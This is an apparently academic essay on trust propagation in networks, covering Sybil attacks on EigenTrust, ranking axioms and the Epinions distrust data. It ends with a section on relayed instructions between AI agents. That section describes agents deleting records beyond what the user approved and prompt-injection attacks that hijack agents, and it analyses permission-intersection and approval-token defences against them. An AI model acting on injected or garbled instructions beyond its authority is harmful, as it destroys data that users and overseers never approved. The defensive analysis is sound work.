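Pre-trusted peers make EigenTrust asymmetric, because exchanging the names of P and its copy now changes the scores. The false P is not on the list p, and no trust flows from the real half of the network into the false half, so every false peer scores zero.

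A group of attackers therefore needs a positive rating from somebody outside it. Let x be the trust that outsiders direct at the group, found by multiplying each outsider's score by the share it gives to group members and adding the results. If the group contains no pre-trusted peer and its members trust only one another, its total score T satisfies T = (1 − a)(T + x), which gives:

T = x(1 − a)/a

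This formula does not depend on the number of identities. With a = 0.2, a closed group of two or more members can hold four times the trust that outsiders direct at it.

In the ring, B trusts M. Suppose M stops trusting P, invents a peer S, and has M and S give all their trust to each other. Trust that used to return to P now stays with them until a restart removes it:

| Restart weight | M's score when honest | M's score with one false peer | M and S together |
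|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.212 | 0.384 | 0.729 |
| 0.2 | 0.173 | 0.284 | 0.512 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

With a = 0.2, M rises from last place to first, and P drops from 0.339 to 0.2. The restart still limits the attack, since with a = 0, M and S would end up with all the trust in the network. A high restart weight reduces M's gain but also concentrates trust on the pre-trusted peers and their immediate contacts. With a = 0.5 and everyone honest, P has more than half of the trust in the ring, and little of it reflects what more distant peers have learned about one another.

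The formula also explains why the spies did so well in the simulations. Extra identities don't increase x, but good service does. The spies earned ratings from honest peers by providing good service, then passed the resulting trust to their partners.

Asymmetry alone is therefore not enough to resist false identities, but Cheng and Friedman also give conditions under which asymmetric functions do. Loiseau separates two standards. The first requires that false identities not raise the attacker's score, and the second that they not improve the attacker's rank either.

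One method that meets only the first treats ratings as the capacities of pipes, and scores a peer by the largest flow that could reach it from a chosen starting point. False identities can't increase this flow, because everything that reaches them must pass through ratings from honest peers. But M can still lower a rival's score. Suppose Alice is the starting point and gives ratings of 1 to both M and Carol, and M also gives Carol a rating of 1. Carol scores 2 and M scores 1. If M moves its rating of Carol to a false identity that nobody else trusts, Carol's score drops to 1, equal to M's.

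PathRank meets both standards. It scores peers by the length of the shortest path from the starting point, and weaker trust makes a link longer. M can't shorten the path to itself, since that path consists of other peers' ratings until it reaches one of M's identities. M can lengthen only the paths that pass through it, and those lead to peers that are already further away than M.

### Axioms for ranking people

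Altman and Tennenholtz approached the problem from the other direction. They wrote down what a personal ranking of other people should satisfy and worked out which rankings are left. In their model, each person either recommends another or doesn't, and the ranking is made from the viewpoint of one person, the source. They propose four axioms:

- Self-confidence: the source ranks above everyone else.
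- Transitivity: if each of Carol's recommenders can be paired with a different recommender of Dana's who ranks at least as high, Dana ranks at least as high as Carol. If Carol has recommenders and all their partners rank strictly higher, so does Dana.
- Ranked independence of irrelevant alternatives: among people the source can reach, the order of any two depends only on how the ranks of their direct recommenders compare.
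- Incentive compatibility: nobody can improve their own position by changing whom they recommend or by inventing identities.

"Transitivity" here concerns the order of a ranking, whereas elsewhere it means that trust passes along a chain. Transitivity and self-confidence together are enough to make rank fall at every hop. In the chain Alice → Bob → Claire, Alice ranks above Bob by self-confidence. Alice is Bob's only recommender and Bob is Claire's, so Bob ranks above Claire by transitivity. The same reasoning extends to longer chains. This argument for per-hop decay requires no probabilities or assumptions about how intermediaries fail.

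Altman and Tennenholtz prove that the only rankings that satisfy all four axioms put distance from the source first. Among people at the same distance, the ranking looks at the strongest recommender and then, optionally, at how many recommenders of that strength each person has. Dropping any one axiom lets in other systems:

| Axiom dropped | A ranking that satisfies the other three |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | People furthest from the source rank highest |
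| Transitivity | The source comes first and everyone else ties |
| Ranked independence | Distance comes first, then the number of shortest paths |
| Incentive compatibility | The number of recommenders comes first, then the strongest recommender |

The first two are useless in practice, so those axioms are easy to accept. The third is quite sensible, since it still resists manipulation and uses more of the network than the rankings that satisfy all four axioms. Ranked independence therefore seems the easiest of the four to give up.

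A serious drawback of putting distance first is that someone with one recommendation from a friend of Alice's always ranks above someone three steps away, even if hundreds of people recommend that second person. Altman and Tennenholtz also point out that the second and third levels of a typical social network contain very many people, so ranking by distance alone leaves most of them tied.

They also tested Personalized PageRank, a version of Google's method for ranking web pages in which all restarts go to the source. EigenTrust with a single pre-trusted peer is essentially the same calculation, except that its links can have unequal weights. Personalized PageRank fails transitivity, ranked independence and incentive compatibility for every restart weight, and satisfies self-confidence only if the restart weight is above one half. In the attack on the ring, M overtook P at a restart weight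 of 0.2, which shows the last failure.

Dividing a fixed unit of trust causes the first two failures. Suppose Alice trusts Bob and Dana equally, and Bob recommends two mechanics while Dana recommends one. Dana's mechanic scores twice as high as either of Bob's, even though each mechanic has one recommender. The same division stops a peer from gaining influence by recommending more people, so a designer who removed it would need another defence.

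### Axioms for passing on opinions

Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-based recommendation systems*, studied a slightly different problem. Some people have tried a product and vote for or against it. Alice hasn't tried it, and wants a recommendation based on whom she trusts, whom they trust, and so on. The answer can be positive, negative or neutral. The researchers start with five axioms:

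- Symmetry: people's names don't matter, and the system treats positive and negative votes alike.
- Positive response: if Alice's recommendation is neutral and she adds a link to a new positive voter, it becomes positive.
- Independence of irrelevant stuff: people Alice cannot reach through links of trust have no effect, nor does it matter whom a voter trusts.
- Neighbourhood consensus: if everyone Bob trusts votes the same way, and those voters have no links to anyone else, the system can treat Bob as having voted that way too.
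- Transitivity: if Alice trusts group A more than group B, and B more than C, she trusts A more than C. She trusts one group more than another if the first group's positive votes outweigh the second group's negative ones.

No system satisfies all five, although any four are compatible. The proof uses a small network in which Alice directly trusts nine people, with four in A, three in B and two in C. Each member of B trusts a different additional member of C, so C has five members.

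If A votes for the product and B votes against it, A wins four to three. If B votes for it and C votes against, B wins three to two, because B's members have voted and their links to C no longer count. By transitivity, Alice should trust A more than C. But if A votes for it and C votes against, B's members do not vote, and each trusts only someone in C. By neighbourhood consensus they count as voting against, so C wins five to four. The contradiction arises because a person who votes stops passing on other people's opinions, so the effective network depends on which two groups vote.

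Andersen and colleagues therefore replace transitivity with two other axioms. Scale invariance requires that duplicating all of a person's links changes nothing. Under trust propagation, if Alice has as many links to Bob as Bob has to other people, the system can replace her links to Bob with direct links to those people without affecting any recommendation.

With these changes, exactly one system remains. It starts a random walk at Alice that follows links of trust and stops at the first person who has voted. Her recommendation is positive if the walk is more likely to end at a positive vote than at a negative one.

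This system has no per-hop decay. Suppose Alice trusts Dana, who votes against the product, and Bob, who starts a chain leading to a positive voter ten hops from Alice. The walk is equally likely to end at either vote, so the recommendation is neutral. Under Personalized PageRank with a restart weight of 0.2, Dana's vote would count more than seven times as much as the positive one if neither voter trusted anyone else.

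Trust propagation assumes that an intermediary does no harm, whereas the axioms for ranking people make rank fall with distance. Neither paper shows whether people in long chains are less reliable. The random walk is reasonable if intermediaries pass opinions on faithfully, but if they sometimes garble them, Dana's vote should count for more.

The random walk also resists false identities. An attacker can't influence the walk before it reaches them, and once it does, the most they can do is end it with the vote they want. A thousand false voters would achieve no more than one. Personalized PageRank lacks this resistance because it counts repeated visits, which let M and S gain in the ring by passing the same trust back and forth. Resistance to Sybil attacks therefore doesn't require trust to decay with distance, provided that attackers can use each arrival only once.

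### What newcomers pay

All these defences depend on people who can already be reached from the starting point through ratings. EigenTrust cannot distinguish an honest newcomer whom nobody has rated from a false identity and gives both a score of zero, so any allowance for newcomers also benefits false identities.

The 10% chance given to peers with a score of zero is such an allowance. If 1,000 of these peers offer a file and 990 belong to one attacker, each honest newcomer has a one in 10,000 chance of serving the download, and may wait a very long time for a first good rating. The attacker gets almost all of the 10%. Removing the allowance would stop the attack but also shut out newcomers completely.

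Kamvar and colleagues propose making each new identity harder to create, such as by requiring the user to solve a puzzle that a computer cannot. Their example was reading distorted text in an image, which computers can now do easily. Loiseau suggests an entry fee to discourage cheats from returning under new names. A fee works because an honest person pays it once while an attacker pays for every identity, but it also deters honest people who can't afford it or who want only one file.

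Peers close to the pre-trusted ones also gain reputation sooner than equally honest peers further away, so the designers who choose the pre-trusted peers decide who gets this advantage. If a pre-trusted peer joins a malicious collective, the restart weight feeds trust into the collective at every step. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few pre-trusted peers, which makes a bad choice less likely but leaves more of the network far from any of them.

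In PGP, each user starts from their own key, so there is no shared starting point. This protects Alice from anyone else's bad choice of starting point, but newcomers have no common score to build up, and someone who has earned the trust of Alice's circle may have to start again with Frank's.

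## What real trust networks show about distance and distrust

All the formulas so far rest on assumptions about how trust passes between people. Data from websites where users rate one another can test these assumptions. Researchers usually hide one rating, predict it from the others, and compare the prediction with the actual rating.

This method tests whether a formula predicts people's trust, not whether that trust is justified. If Alice trusts a swindler, a formula that predicts she will distrust him is marked wrong. To find out how far she should trust people, researchers would also need to know how those people later behaved.

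The ratings also tend to combine functional and referral trust. *A Definition of Trust for Computing with Social Networks* acknowledges the difference but recommends a single rating for both, because websites rarely ask users to make such fine distinctions. Such data cannot be used to test Jøsang's condition that every link except the last must be referral trust.

### Distance and accuracy

FilmTrust was a website where people rated films and also rated their friends' taste in films. The site kept the ratings of friends private so that nobody had to worry about giving offence. Katz and Golbeck (2006), in *Prioritized Default Logic with Trust Values*, describe tests on FilmTrust, which then had about 700 users, and on the Trust Project, a similar network of about 2,000. The tests ignored the direct link between two users and looked for longer paths between them. The table shows the smallest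 average error for each path length, in points on a ten-point scale:

| Lowest trust rating on the path | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.52 | 1.92 | 2.44 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.70 | 2.05 | 2.52 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 2.08 | 2.37 | 2.92 |

Accuracy falls with every added link, even when all the ratings on the path are 10. A path of three links rated 10 is about as accurate as a two-link path whose lowest rating is 7. However, the calculation used the error expected for each trust rating along the path, so part of the loss of accuracy on longer paths may come from the method.

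A larger error also doesn't mean lower trust. Alice may underestimate a distant stranger's trustworthiness as often as she overestimates it, which fits subjective logic, where uncertainty grows with distance, better than a product of trust values that falls towards zero.

TidalTrust, the algorithm that came out of these tests, uses only the shortest chains to the target, and among those only the ones with the most trusted intermediaries. It averages their ratings of the target, giving more weight to people the trustor trusts more, but doesn't lower the result for distance or doubt. Suppose Alice trusts Bob at 6, Bob trusts Eric at 9, and no other chain leads to Eric. The average is (6 × 9)/6 = 9, so Alice trusts Eric more than she trusts Bob, which breaks the ceiling rule.

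Katz and Golbeck compared TidalTrust with the plain average of everyone's ratings of the target. TidalTrust's average error was 1.35 points on FilmTrust, compared with 1.93 for the plain average, and 1.09 on the Trust Project, compared with 1.43. They did not compare TidalTrust with discounting formulas, whose results are not on users' rating scale. The tests support using short chains of trusted people, but they don't show whether the product, the minimum or some other rule best matches how people trust.

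### When a personal measure helps

FilmTrust users also rated films, which made it possible to test whether trusted people gave good advice. In *Generating Predictive Movie Recommendations from Trust in Social Networks*, Golbeck predicted users' film ratings from those of people they trusted, either directly or as inferred by TidalTrust. The test covered 1,152 films and the roughly 350 members who had social connections on the site.

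Overall, these predictions were no more accurate than the film's average rating, but they were more accurate when the user disagreed with that average by at least half a star. When the disagreement was at least one star, they were also more accurate than a standard method based on users with similar past ratings. Each time Golbeck raised the minimum disagreement by half a star, the error of the trust-based predictions grew by less than 0.1 stars on average.

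Choosing cases where the average was wrong makes the average look bad. Alice also can't know before she sees a film whether she will disagree with the average, so she can't tell which prediction to follow. But the small rise in error suggests that her friends' ratings contain information about her taste that the average leaves out.

Personal measures of trust in people seem to help in much the same circumstances. Massa and Avesani (2007), in *Trust metrics on controversial users*, studied Epinions, a site where users reviewed products and marked other users as trusted or distrusted. A significant share of its users were controversial, meaning many people trusted them and many others distrusted them. If 60 people trust Frank and 40 distrust him, a global verdict must differ from at least 40 of their judgments, whereas a personal measure could in principle match all 100.

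Massa and Avesani therefore argue for personal measures. They warn that global scores can lead to a tyranny of the majority, but also that personal scores can lead to echo chambers, where people hear mainly from those who already agree with them.

Whether Alice should prefer a personal measure depends on why people disagree about Frank. If their tastes in reviews differ, she should listen to people like herself. If the 60 who trust him are his accomplices, the other 40 are right, and their warning is useful to everyone. Alice can't tell which is true from the trust ratings alone.

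### How much complete trust a large network needs

In *Trust transitivity in social networks*, Richters and Peixoto calculated the average trust between randomly chosen pairs of people in very large networks, assuming the product rule holds. They measured one person's trust in another by the best chain between them.

Suppose everyone trusts ten others, chosen at random. Alice can reach about ten people in one step, a hundred in two and a million in six. If every link has a trust value of 0.9, her trust in a typical member of a million-person network is about 0.9⁶, or 0.53. In a network of a billion people, she needs about nine steps, and her trust drops to 0.39. Average trust tends to zero as the network grows, however close to 1 the link values are.

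Links of exactly 1, which Richters and Peixoto call absolute trust, prevent this because they add no discount. There must be enough of them to connect a large part of the network without weaker links. In their random networks, this happens once people have more than one absolute link each on average. If people average ten links each, more than one link in ten must be absolute. Around this threshold, average trust jumps from zero to a positive value if people have similar numbers of links, and rises gradually if a few people have far more links than the rest.

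The threshold applies strictly only to networks of unlimited size. In simulated networks of a million people, some trust remained even without absolute links, because distances grow slowly as a network expands. The result also depends on the product rule and would not hold under the minimum rule.

Richters and Peixoto also applied the product rule to the PGP web of trust from November 2009. They used its largest strongly connected component, which had about 40,000 keys with an average of 7.6 certifications each. Nearly all certifiers had left the level of checking at its generic setting, so the data didn't show how far each certification deserved trust. The researchers assigned a value of 1 to a chosen share of certifications and 0.5 to the others.

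Average trust was highest when the absolute links were those on the largest number of shortest paths. Many of these links were around central certifiers such as CAcert, an organisation that certifies keys for the public. Average trust was lowest when the absolute links were inside close-knit groups. But relying on a few central certifiers makes fraud easier, since someone who deceives them gains the trust of much of the network. The study assigned hypothetical trust values to a real network of certifications, so these results do not show how much PGP users trusted one another.

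### Praise and warnings about strangers

Data from websites rarely show why one person trusts another. Alice may trust Eric because Bob recommended him, or because she and Bob like the same things and each found Eric independently. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only the information Alice receives.

In *The Impact of Third-Party Information on Trust*, Bozoyan and Vogt (2016) varied whether information about a possible exchange partner came from a friend or a stranger, whether it was gossip or personal experience, and whether it was positive or negative. Negative information reduced people's trust more than positive information increased it.

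Most of the formulas do not have this asymmetry. For example, subjective logic's standard operator multiplies Bob's belief and disbelief by the same number. The later method of Jøsang, Ažderska and Marsh can reproduce the asymmetry because it uses separate opinions for praise and criticism.

The experiment does not show that people give warnings too much weight. A buyer who would lose more from a dishonest seller than she would gain from an honest one has good reason to act on a fairly weak warning. A model could account for this by applying the same discount to praise and criticism, then requiring more trust before she buys.

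### The enemy of an enemy

Suppose Alice distrusts Bob, and Bob distrusts Carol. *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) describes two opposite conclusions that Alice could draw about Carol. If Bob's values are the reverse of hers, she may get on well with the people he dislikes. Distrust then multiplies like a negative number, so two distrusts produce trust. But if Alice distrusts Bob because his judgement is worse than hers, and Bob thinks Carol's judgement is worse than his, Alice should distrust Carol even more than she distrusts Bob.

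Social scientists have a theory for each view. Balance theory holds that the friend of a friend is a friend and that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. In the 1960s, Davis proposed a weaker version without the claim about enemies. *Signed Networks in Social Media* (2010) sets out status theory, in which people link positively to those who rank above them and negatively to those who rank below. If Alice has a negative link to Bob and Bob has one to Carol, then Alice ranks above Carol, so her link to Carol should also be negative.

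Trust models have several ways to handle these cases. They can discard distrust completely, or pass it one step, so that Alice accepts a trusted friend's warning but ignores anything a distrusted person says. They can also multiply signs, as balance theory implies. The table compares these rules with status theory:

| Alice's view of Bob | Bob's view of Carol | Discard distrust | Pass it one step | Multiply signs | Status theory |
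|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust | Trust | Trust | Trust | Trust |
| Trust | Distrust | No conclusion | Distrust | Distrust | No conclusion |
| Distrust | Trust | No conclusion | No conclusion | Distrust | No conclusion |
| Distrust | Distrust | No conclusion | No conclusion | Trust | Distrust |

Subjective logic's standard operator follows the one-step rule, so a chain can produce disbelief in the target only if its last link is negative.

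Multiplying signs can make users distrust themselves when chains form a loop. If Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol and Carol distrusts Alice, the product around the loop is negative. Guha and colleagues note that going around such a loop repeatedly can overwhelm opinions that a user has explicitly stated. In methods like EigenTrust, negative values can make the scores complex numbers. The scores also no longer describe a visitor moving between peers at random, because a probability cannot be negative.

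Counting the triangles of users that fit each theory is one way to test the two theories. *Negative Link Prediction in Social Media* (2014) finds that 92.3% of triangles on Epinions and 93.0% on the technology news site Slashdot fit balance theory, while 94.7% and 93.4% fit status theory. *A Survey of Signed Network Mining in Social Media* (2015) cites figures for balance theory of 94.1% on Epinions, 91.2% on Slashdot and 90.9% on Wikipedia.

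These percentages would be high even by chance. About 85% of the links on Epinions are positive, so if the signs were scattered at random, about 68% of triangles would still be balanced, mostly because all three links would be positive. Status theory would fit 75% of triangles if the links pointed in random directions. Both theories do better than chance, but most of the triangles counted are made up mostly of positive links, and the theories usually agree on those. The totals therefore can't show whether people trust their enemies' enemies.

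### Predicting hidden links on Epinions

Guha and colleagues tested the rules for distrust on Epinions data covering 131,829 users and 841,372 links. The site paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, which encouraged some to cheat. Partly to deal with this, it introduced distrust ratings about six months after its launch.

The researchers hid 3,250 links one at a time and used 81 schemes to predict whether each was trust or distrust. Always guessing "trust" would be wrong only 15% of the time, so they also measured errors on a set of 996 links, half trust and half distrust.

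The schemes differed in how they treated distrust and in how they inferred trust from existing links. One method follows a chain from Alice to the people her friends trust. Another, co-citation, uses the links of people who agree with her. If Alice and Bob both trust Dana, and Bob also trusts Eric, it predicts that Alice will trust Eric, even if she has no opinion of Bob. A combined method uses both, along with two weaker clues: whether the other person trusts Alice, and whether people trust the same third parties.

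The table gives errors on the balanced set for schemes that repeated the inference 20 times without reducing the weight of longer paths:

| Inference used | Discard distrust | Pass it one step | Multiply signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains only | 17.5% | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| Co-citation only | 19.0% | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| Combined | 18.0% | 14.7% | 18.0% |

The combined scheme with one-step distrust was the best of all 81 and was wrong about 6.4% of the full set. One percentage point on the balanced set is about ten links, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. But passing distrust one step also did best in the six other comparisons without a discount for length, which used different ways of turning scores into verdicts.

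In one of those comparisons, multiplying signs gave the wrong verdict on 36.5% of the full set, more than twice the error of always guessing "trust". This version of the method used only chains and gave a verdict of "trust" for a fixed share of the people Alice might be asked about.

One-step distrust was not always the most accurate method. When the scheme used only chains and each extra step halved a path's weight, the error on the balanced set was 16.3% for discarding distrust, 20.5% for one-step distrust and 29.5% for multiplying signs. On the full set, however, the error was 18.9% for discarding distrust and 9.8% for one-step distrust.

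Co-citation surprised the researchers by predicting hidden links about as well as chains did, even though it doesn't pass trust through an intermediary. People who trust the same person apparently tend to agree about others too. A formula based on chains may therefore predict trust well because friends resemble one another, even if none of them acted on another's recommendation.

The results also give little guidance on how fast trust should decay, and the discount made less difference than the method of turning scores into verdicts. The errors in the table come from ranking a user's predicted score for Eric among the scores of people the user has already judged, then copying the user's most common verdict on those ranked nearest to him. With this method, the combined scheme with one-step distrust had a balanced error of 14.7% without any discount for length, 17.1% when each step reduced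 a path's weight by a tenth, and 19.0% when each step halved it. Under the fixed-share method, the same discounts gave 25.3%, 25.3% and 24.7%.

Distance may still be harmful despite this result. After 20 rounds without a restart, the scores probably depend very little on who is asking, much as in EigenTrust without a restart weight. The best scheme may therefore work by measuring how popular someone is and then adjusting for Alice's own standards, rather than by tracing trust along long chains.

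The hidden links are also a weak test of distance. In a smaller experiment that used chains only and discarded distrust, the balanced error fell from 30.0% after one round to 15.3% after four, and further rounds did not help. Most of the hidden pairs were only two steps apart. Users can rate only people they have come across, so the data provide little evidence about distant strangers, whom Alice may be able to judge only through a long chain.

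### Why the reason for distrust matters

A single mark for distrust does not show whether someone is dishonest, incompetent or merely different. The right response to Bob's opinion of Carol depends on which of these he is:

| Why Alice distrusts Bob | What his distrust of Carol tells her |
|---|---|
| He judges people no better than chance | Nothing, so she should fall back on the base rate or her own evidence |
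| His tastes are reliably the opposite of hers | Carol may suit her |
| He lies, but she doesn't know how | Nothing she can safely use |
| He is less skilled than she is, and he has compared his skill with Carol's | Carol is probably less skilled still |

Status theory describes the last case. If Alice usually beats Bob at chess and Bob usually beats Carol, Alice can expect to beat Carol. Bob's results against Carol are evidence even if Alice doesn't respect his opinions about chess. But if Bob has only said that Carol plays badly, Alice has reason to ignore him, because his judgement is poor.

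Dishonesty is harder to deal with than incompetence because a liar who knows that Alice reverses his verdicts, as in the reversal formula, can exploit this. An incompetent judge does not adapt to her, so Alice can correct for his mistakes if they follow a steady pattern.

Passing distrust one step is therefore a sensible default, and it has the best support from the Epinions tests. Before Alice treats Bob's criticism as a recommendation, she should check whether the people he criticised turned out better than people in general. If eight of the ten garages he condemned served her well, that counts in favour of the next one he condemns only if fewer than eight in ten garages overall are good.

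## What the models imply for relayed instructions between AI agents

A user asks an AI agent, the coordinator, to tidy up her company's database and says it can delete the old test records once a colleague has backed them up. The coordinator tells a second agent that the user is happy for the old test records to be deleted. The second agent hands the work to a third, whose tools can delete records permanently, with the message "the user approved deleting the old records". Each message is an honest and reasonable summary of the one before, but the first left out the backup condition and the second left out the word "test". The database also holds thousands of old customer records, which the last message appears to cover.

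The third agent has never dealt with the user, so it has three questions to settle:

- Origin: did the user say it?
- Meaning: did the message keep its meaning on the way?
- Coverage: does the approval cover the deletion that the third agent is about to carry out?

Origin and meaning depend on how faithfully the other agents reported, so they are questions about testimony, and discounting applies to them. Coverage is a question of authority because it depends on who has the power to permit what. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction using two graphs. A delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, while a provenance graph records where each piece of content came from. The system should consult both before an agent uses a tool, because an unreliable message may have prompted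 an action that the agent has enough authority to take.

### What the relays' word is worth

Suppose the third agent's belief in the second agent's reports and the second agent's belief in the coordinator's reports are both 0.9. The coordinator heard the user directly, so the instruction is relayed twice, and discounting leaves the third agent with a belief of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Whether 0.81 is enough depends on the stakes. Let G be the gain from a deletion the user wanted and L the loss from one she didn't want. If p is the probability that she wanted it, deleting has a positive expected value only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that p must exceed L/(L + G). If L is nineteen times G, the threshold is 0.95, and the third agent should not delete anything yet. It could archive the records instead. If the loss from archiving the wrong records is no greater than the gain from archiving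 the right ones, the threshold is at most 0.5, and the same message is enough to act on.

The figure of 0.9 combines two ways a relay can fail. If each relay has a 0.99 chance of not inventing an approval and a 0.91 chance of keeping the meaning of a real one, the product is about 0.90. Over two relays, the chance that the approval is real is 0.98, but the chance that a real one kept its meaning is only 0.83. Most of the doubt in this example is therefore about meaning, and preventing forgery alone would not remove it.

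Surapani and colleagues describe how an agent's action can drift away from the request behind it. Planning steps, retrieved documents, tool outputs and handovers to sub-agents may come between the two, and a sub-agent may have its own hidden instructions and memory. This loss differs from the random reversals considered earlier because a message's meaning can change even if every relay copies it word for word. The user may have told the coordinator that "old" meant anything from before the company's move to new software in March, but if the third agent's own instructions define old records as those more than a year old, it will delete a different set. The same problem arose in the backup-key case, where Carol's message meant one thing to Bob and another to Alice.

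### What a signature settles

A signed record that the third agent can check for itself removes most of the doubt about where an instruction came from. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes such a record for chains of AI agents. The person or system that starts the job signs a first block, which lists the permitted actions, a spending limit, a maximum number of delegations and an expiry time. Each agent that passes work on adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the next agent, narrows the permissions and describes the purpose of the delegation. A block that widens any permission fails the check.

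The third agent can check the whole chain without trusting either relay. Christianson uses signatures to show that reliance need not involve trust, since Alice may be able to verify Bob's signature even though she couldn't have produced it. In Prakash's tests, each delegation added only 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain of five delegations took less than a millisecond. The system also rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

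Rejecting a bad token is easier than noticing that a genuine one misdescribes what the user wanted. Each agent writes its own description of the purpose. The second agent could therefore sign the words "the user approved deleting the old records", but its signature would prove only that it had written them. In the example, certainty about origin raises the third agent's belief from 0.81 to 0.83, still far below 0.95.

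The record is more useful if the first block includes the user's exact words. The third agent can then read "test" and "backed up" for itself instead of relying on the summaries, though it still has to work out what she meant by "old". If the coordinator's software signed the first block on the user's behalf, the signature proves only what the software recorded, which may already be a summary.

### Why belief does not create permission

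Even if the third agent knew that the instruction came from the user and that she meant to include the customer records, it still might not be allowed to delete them. The user might be a sales assistant with no right to delete customer records, or the company might have to keep them for a court case.

An approval is an exercise of jurisdiction. It permits the deletion because it comes from someone with the power to permit it, whereas trust concerns whether to believe a report that she gave it. One could object that this still makes authority a matter of testimony. If the user has the power, her words create the permission, so good evidence that she said them is good evidence that the permission exists.

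Even so, evidence that a permission exists is not the permission itself. If the third agent is 81% sure of an approval that the user never gave, it has no permission, however reasonable its belief. Christianson mentions the "phantom withdrawals" that banks and their customers argue about. The bank is sure the customer authorised the withdrawal, because it trusts its security equipment, and the customer is equally sure they did not. If the customer is right, the bank's confidence doesn't make the withdrawal authorised, though it explains why the bank paid out and may affect who bears the loss.

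Even certainty about her words would give the third agent no more than the user had to give, or more than the agents in between could pass on. This is authority attenuation. The usual way to calculate it is by intersection, in which each agent receives only the permissions that both its delegator holds and its own role allows. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, has software outside the AI model calculate the intersection at every hop, so no agent can decide its own share. In the deletion case, the result might look like this:

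| Party | What its role allows | What it holds after intersection |
|---|---|---|
| User | Read, edit and delete customer records, test records and invoices | The same |
| Coordinator | Read, edit and delete customer and test records, and send email | Read, edit and delete customer and test records |
| Second agent | Read and delete test records and invoices | Read and delete test records |
| Third agent | Read and delete everything in the database | Read and delete test records |

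The third agent has the widest access of the three, so a misleading message to it is especially dangerous. On this job, however, it can delete only test records, and no message from the second agent can change that limit.

Authority is therefore subject to the ceiling rule but doesn't decay with each hop. If every role allowed everything the user is permitted to do, the hundredth agent would have the same permissions as the first. An agent also needs both permission and good reason to believe the user wants the action. If it has full permission but little reason to think she wants the deletion, it should ask her. Even with excellent evidence of her wishes, an agent without permission needs a new grant from someone who can give it.

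### The deletion under four trust models

None of the trust models described earlier was designed for such a case, so each has to be adapted slightly. For the models that use numbers, the table assumes that every relay has a value of 0.9 and that the third agent requires 0.95.

| Model | Result for the message | What the third agent does |
|---|---|---|
| PGP-style threshold | Accepted if the second agent has full owner trust, not accepted if it has marginal trust | Deletes in the first case, waits for two more agents to vouch in the second |
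| Subjective logic, standard operator | Belief 0.81, disbelief 0, uncertainty 0.19 | Looks for more evidence |
| EigenTrust | A score for the second agent but none for the message | Follows the second agent if its score is higher than those of agents that disagree |
| Minimum | 0.9 | Does not delete |

The PGP-style threshold is the same for one temporary file as for the whole customer database. Three marginally trusted agents would meet it even if they had all heard of the approval from one source. PGP's trust signatures come closer to handling authority, but they delegate only the power to vouch for keys and to appoint others to do so.

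Subjective logic describes the third agent's position best. The agent has no reason to think the approval is false, but it doesn't know enough to act, so it should ask a question rather than refuse. Deciding by expected value is dangerous because that value depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected value is 0.905 and the agent waits. If nine in ten relayed approvals in the company are genuine and the designer sets the base rate at 0.9, the expected value rises to 0.98 and the agent deletes the records. Any base rate above about 0.74 leads to deletion, even if most of those approvals concerned much less serious acts. The threshold should therefore apply to belief, not expected value.

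Double counting can also push the message past the threshold. Suppose the coordinator also tells another agent about the approval, and that agent, again reliable at 0.9, confirms it. Treating the two chains as independent gives 1 − 0.19², or 0.96. Counting the coordinator's report only once gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²), or 0.89.

EigenTrust is the least suitable of the four because its scores are shares of trust, which nobody can compare with a required probability of 0.95. The second agent may also have earned a high score by finishing hundreds of reports quickly, which is little evidence of how carefully it repeats instructions. Above all, a high reputation doesn't give an agent any permissions, just as a company's best-regarded employee may have no right to sign its cheques.

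The minimum rule gives the right answer here only because each relay is below 0.95 on its own. With relays at 0.96, it would allow the deletion after any number of rounds of summarising, whereas the product falls to 0.92 after two.

All four models leave out coverage. However good the third agent's evidence about the second agent, none of the models would show that the customer records were outside its permissions.

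### How the 2026 proposals limit authority

Muruaga starts with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. They do damage only if the agent has the authority to carry them out, so Muruaga focuses on limiting that authority. Muruaga assumes that an attacker may control any one agent in the chain, so messages from other agents count as data, never as authorisation. High-impact actions need a valid approval token, which software outside the AI model checks. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" cannot replace this check because the AI model may ignore it.

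Formally, Muruaga describes an agent's scope by four sets: the resources R it may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it may not perform in the same session. When one agent delegates to another, their scopes combine as follows:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

An action is permitted only if every party in the relay chain permits it, and a prohibition set by any party binds all later agents. If the user forbids deleting a set of records together with its backup, no later agent may delete both, even if its own role allows each deletion separately. Bans on combinations matter because an agent can often do harm by combining actions that are harmless on their own, such as reading a confidential document and emailing an outsider.

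Muruaga also gives each job a budget for damage. Every resource has a "blast" value between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach a resource only if enough of the budget remains. Suppose the budget is 0.6, the customer records have a value of 0.5 and the coordinator's actions have already used 0.2. Only 0.4 remains, so no later agent can reach the customer records. Muruaga proves that the set of reachable resources can never grow from one agent to the next, because the permitted resources only shrink, the budget's ceiling never rises, and each agent inherits what its predecessors have used. If that usage didn't carry over, an agent that had used up its budget could get a new one by delegating.

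The four sets list resources and actions separately, so an agent that has to read customer records and delete test records would get both tables and both actions, and could delete the customer records. Muruaga's optional map, which lists the resources each type of action may be used on, prevents this if someone fills it in correctly before the job starts.

In one test, Muruaga assumed that an attacker had already taken over the model, and inserted the attacker's command directly after the agent's first legitimate action. A check against the declared purpose of the job reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%. The restrictions also lowered the measure of useful work by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. The attacks were hostile commands, but a check that ignores the wording of messages should also work against careless summaries. The check can't detect when a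 permitted action is wrong. If all the agents' roles had covered the customer records and the declared purpose had been to delete old records, the check would have allowed the deletion.

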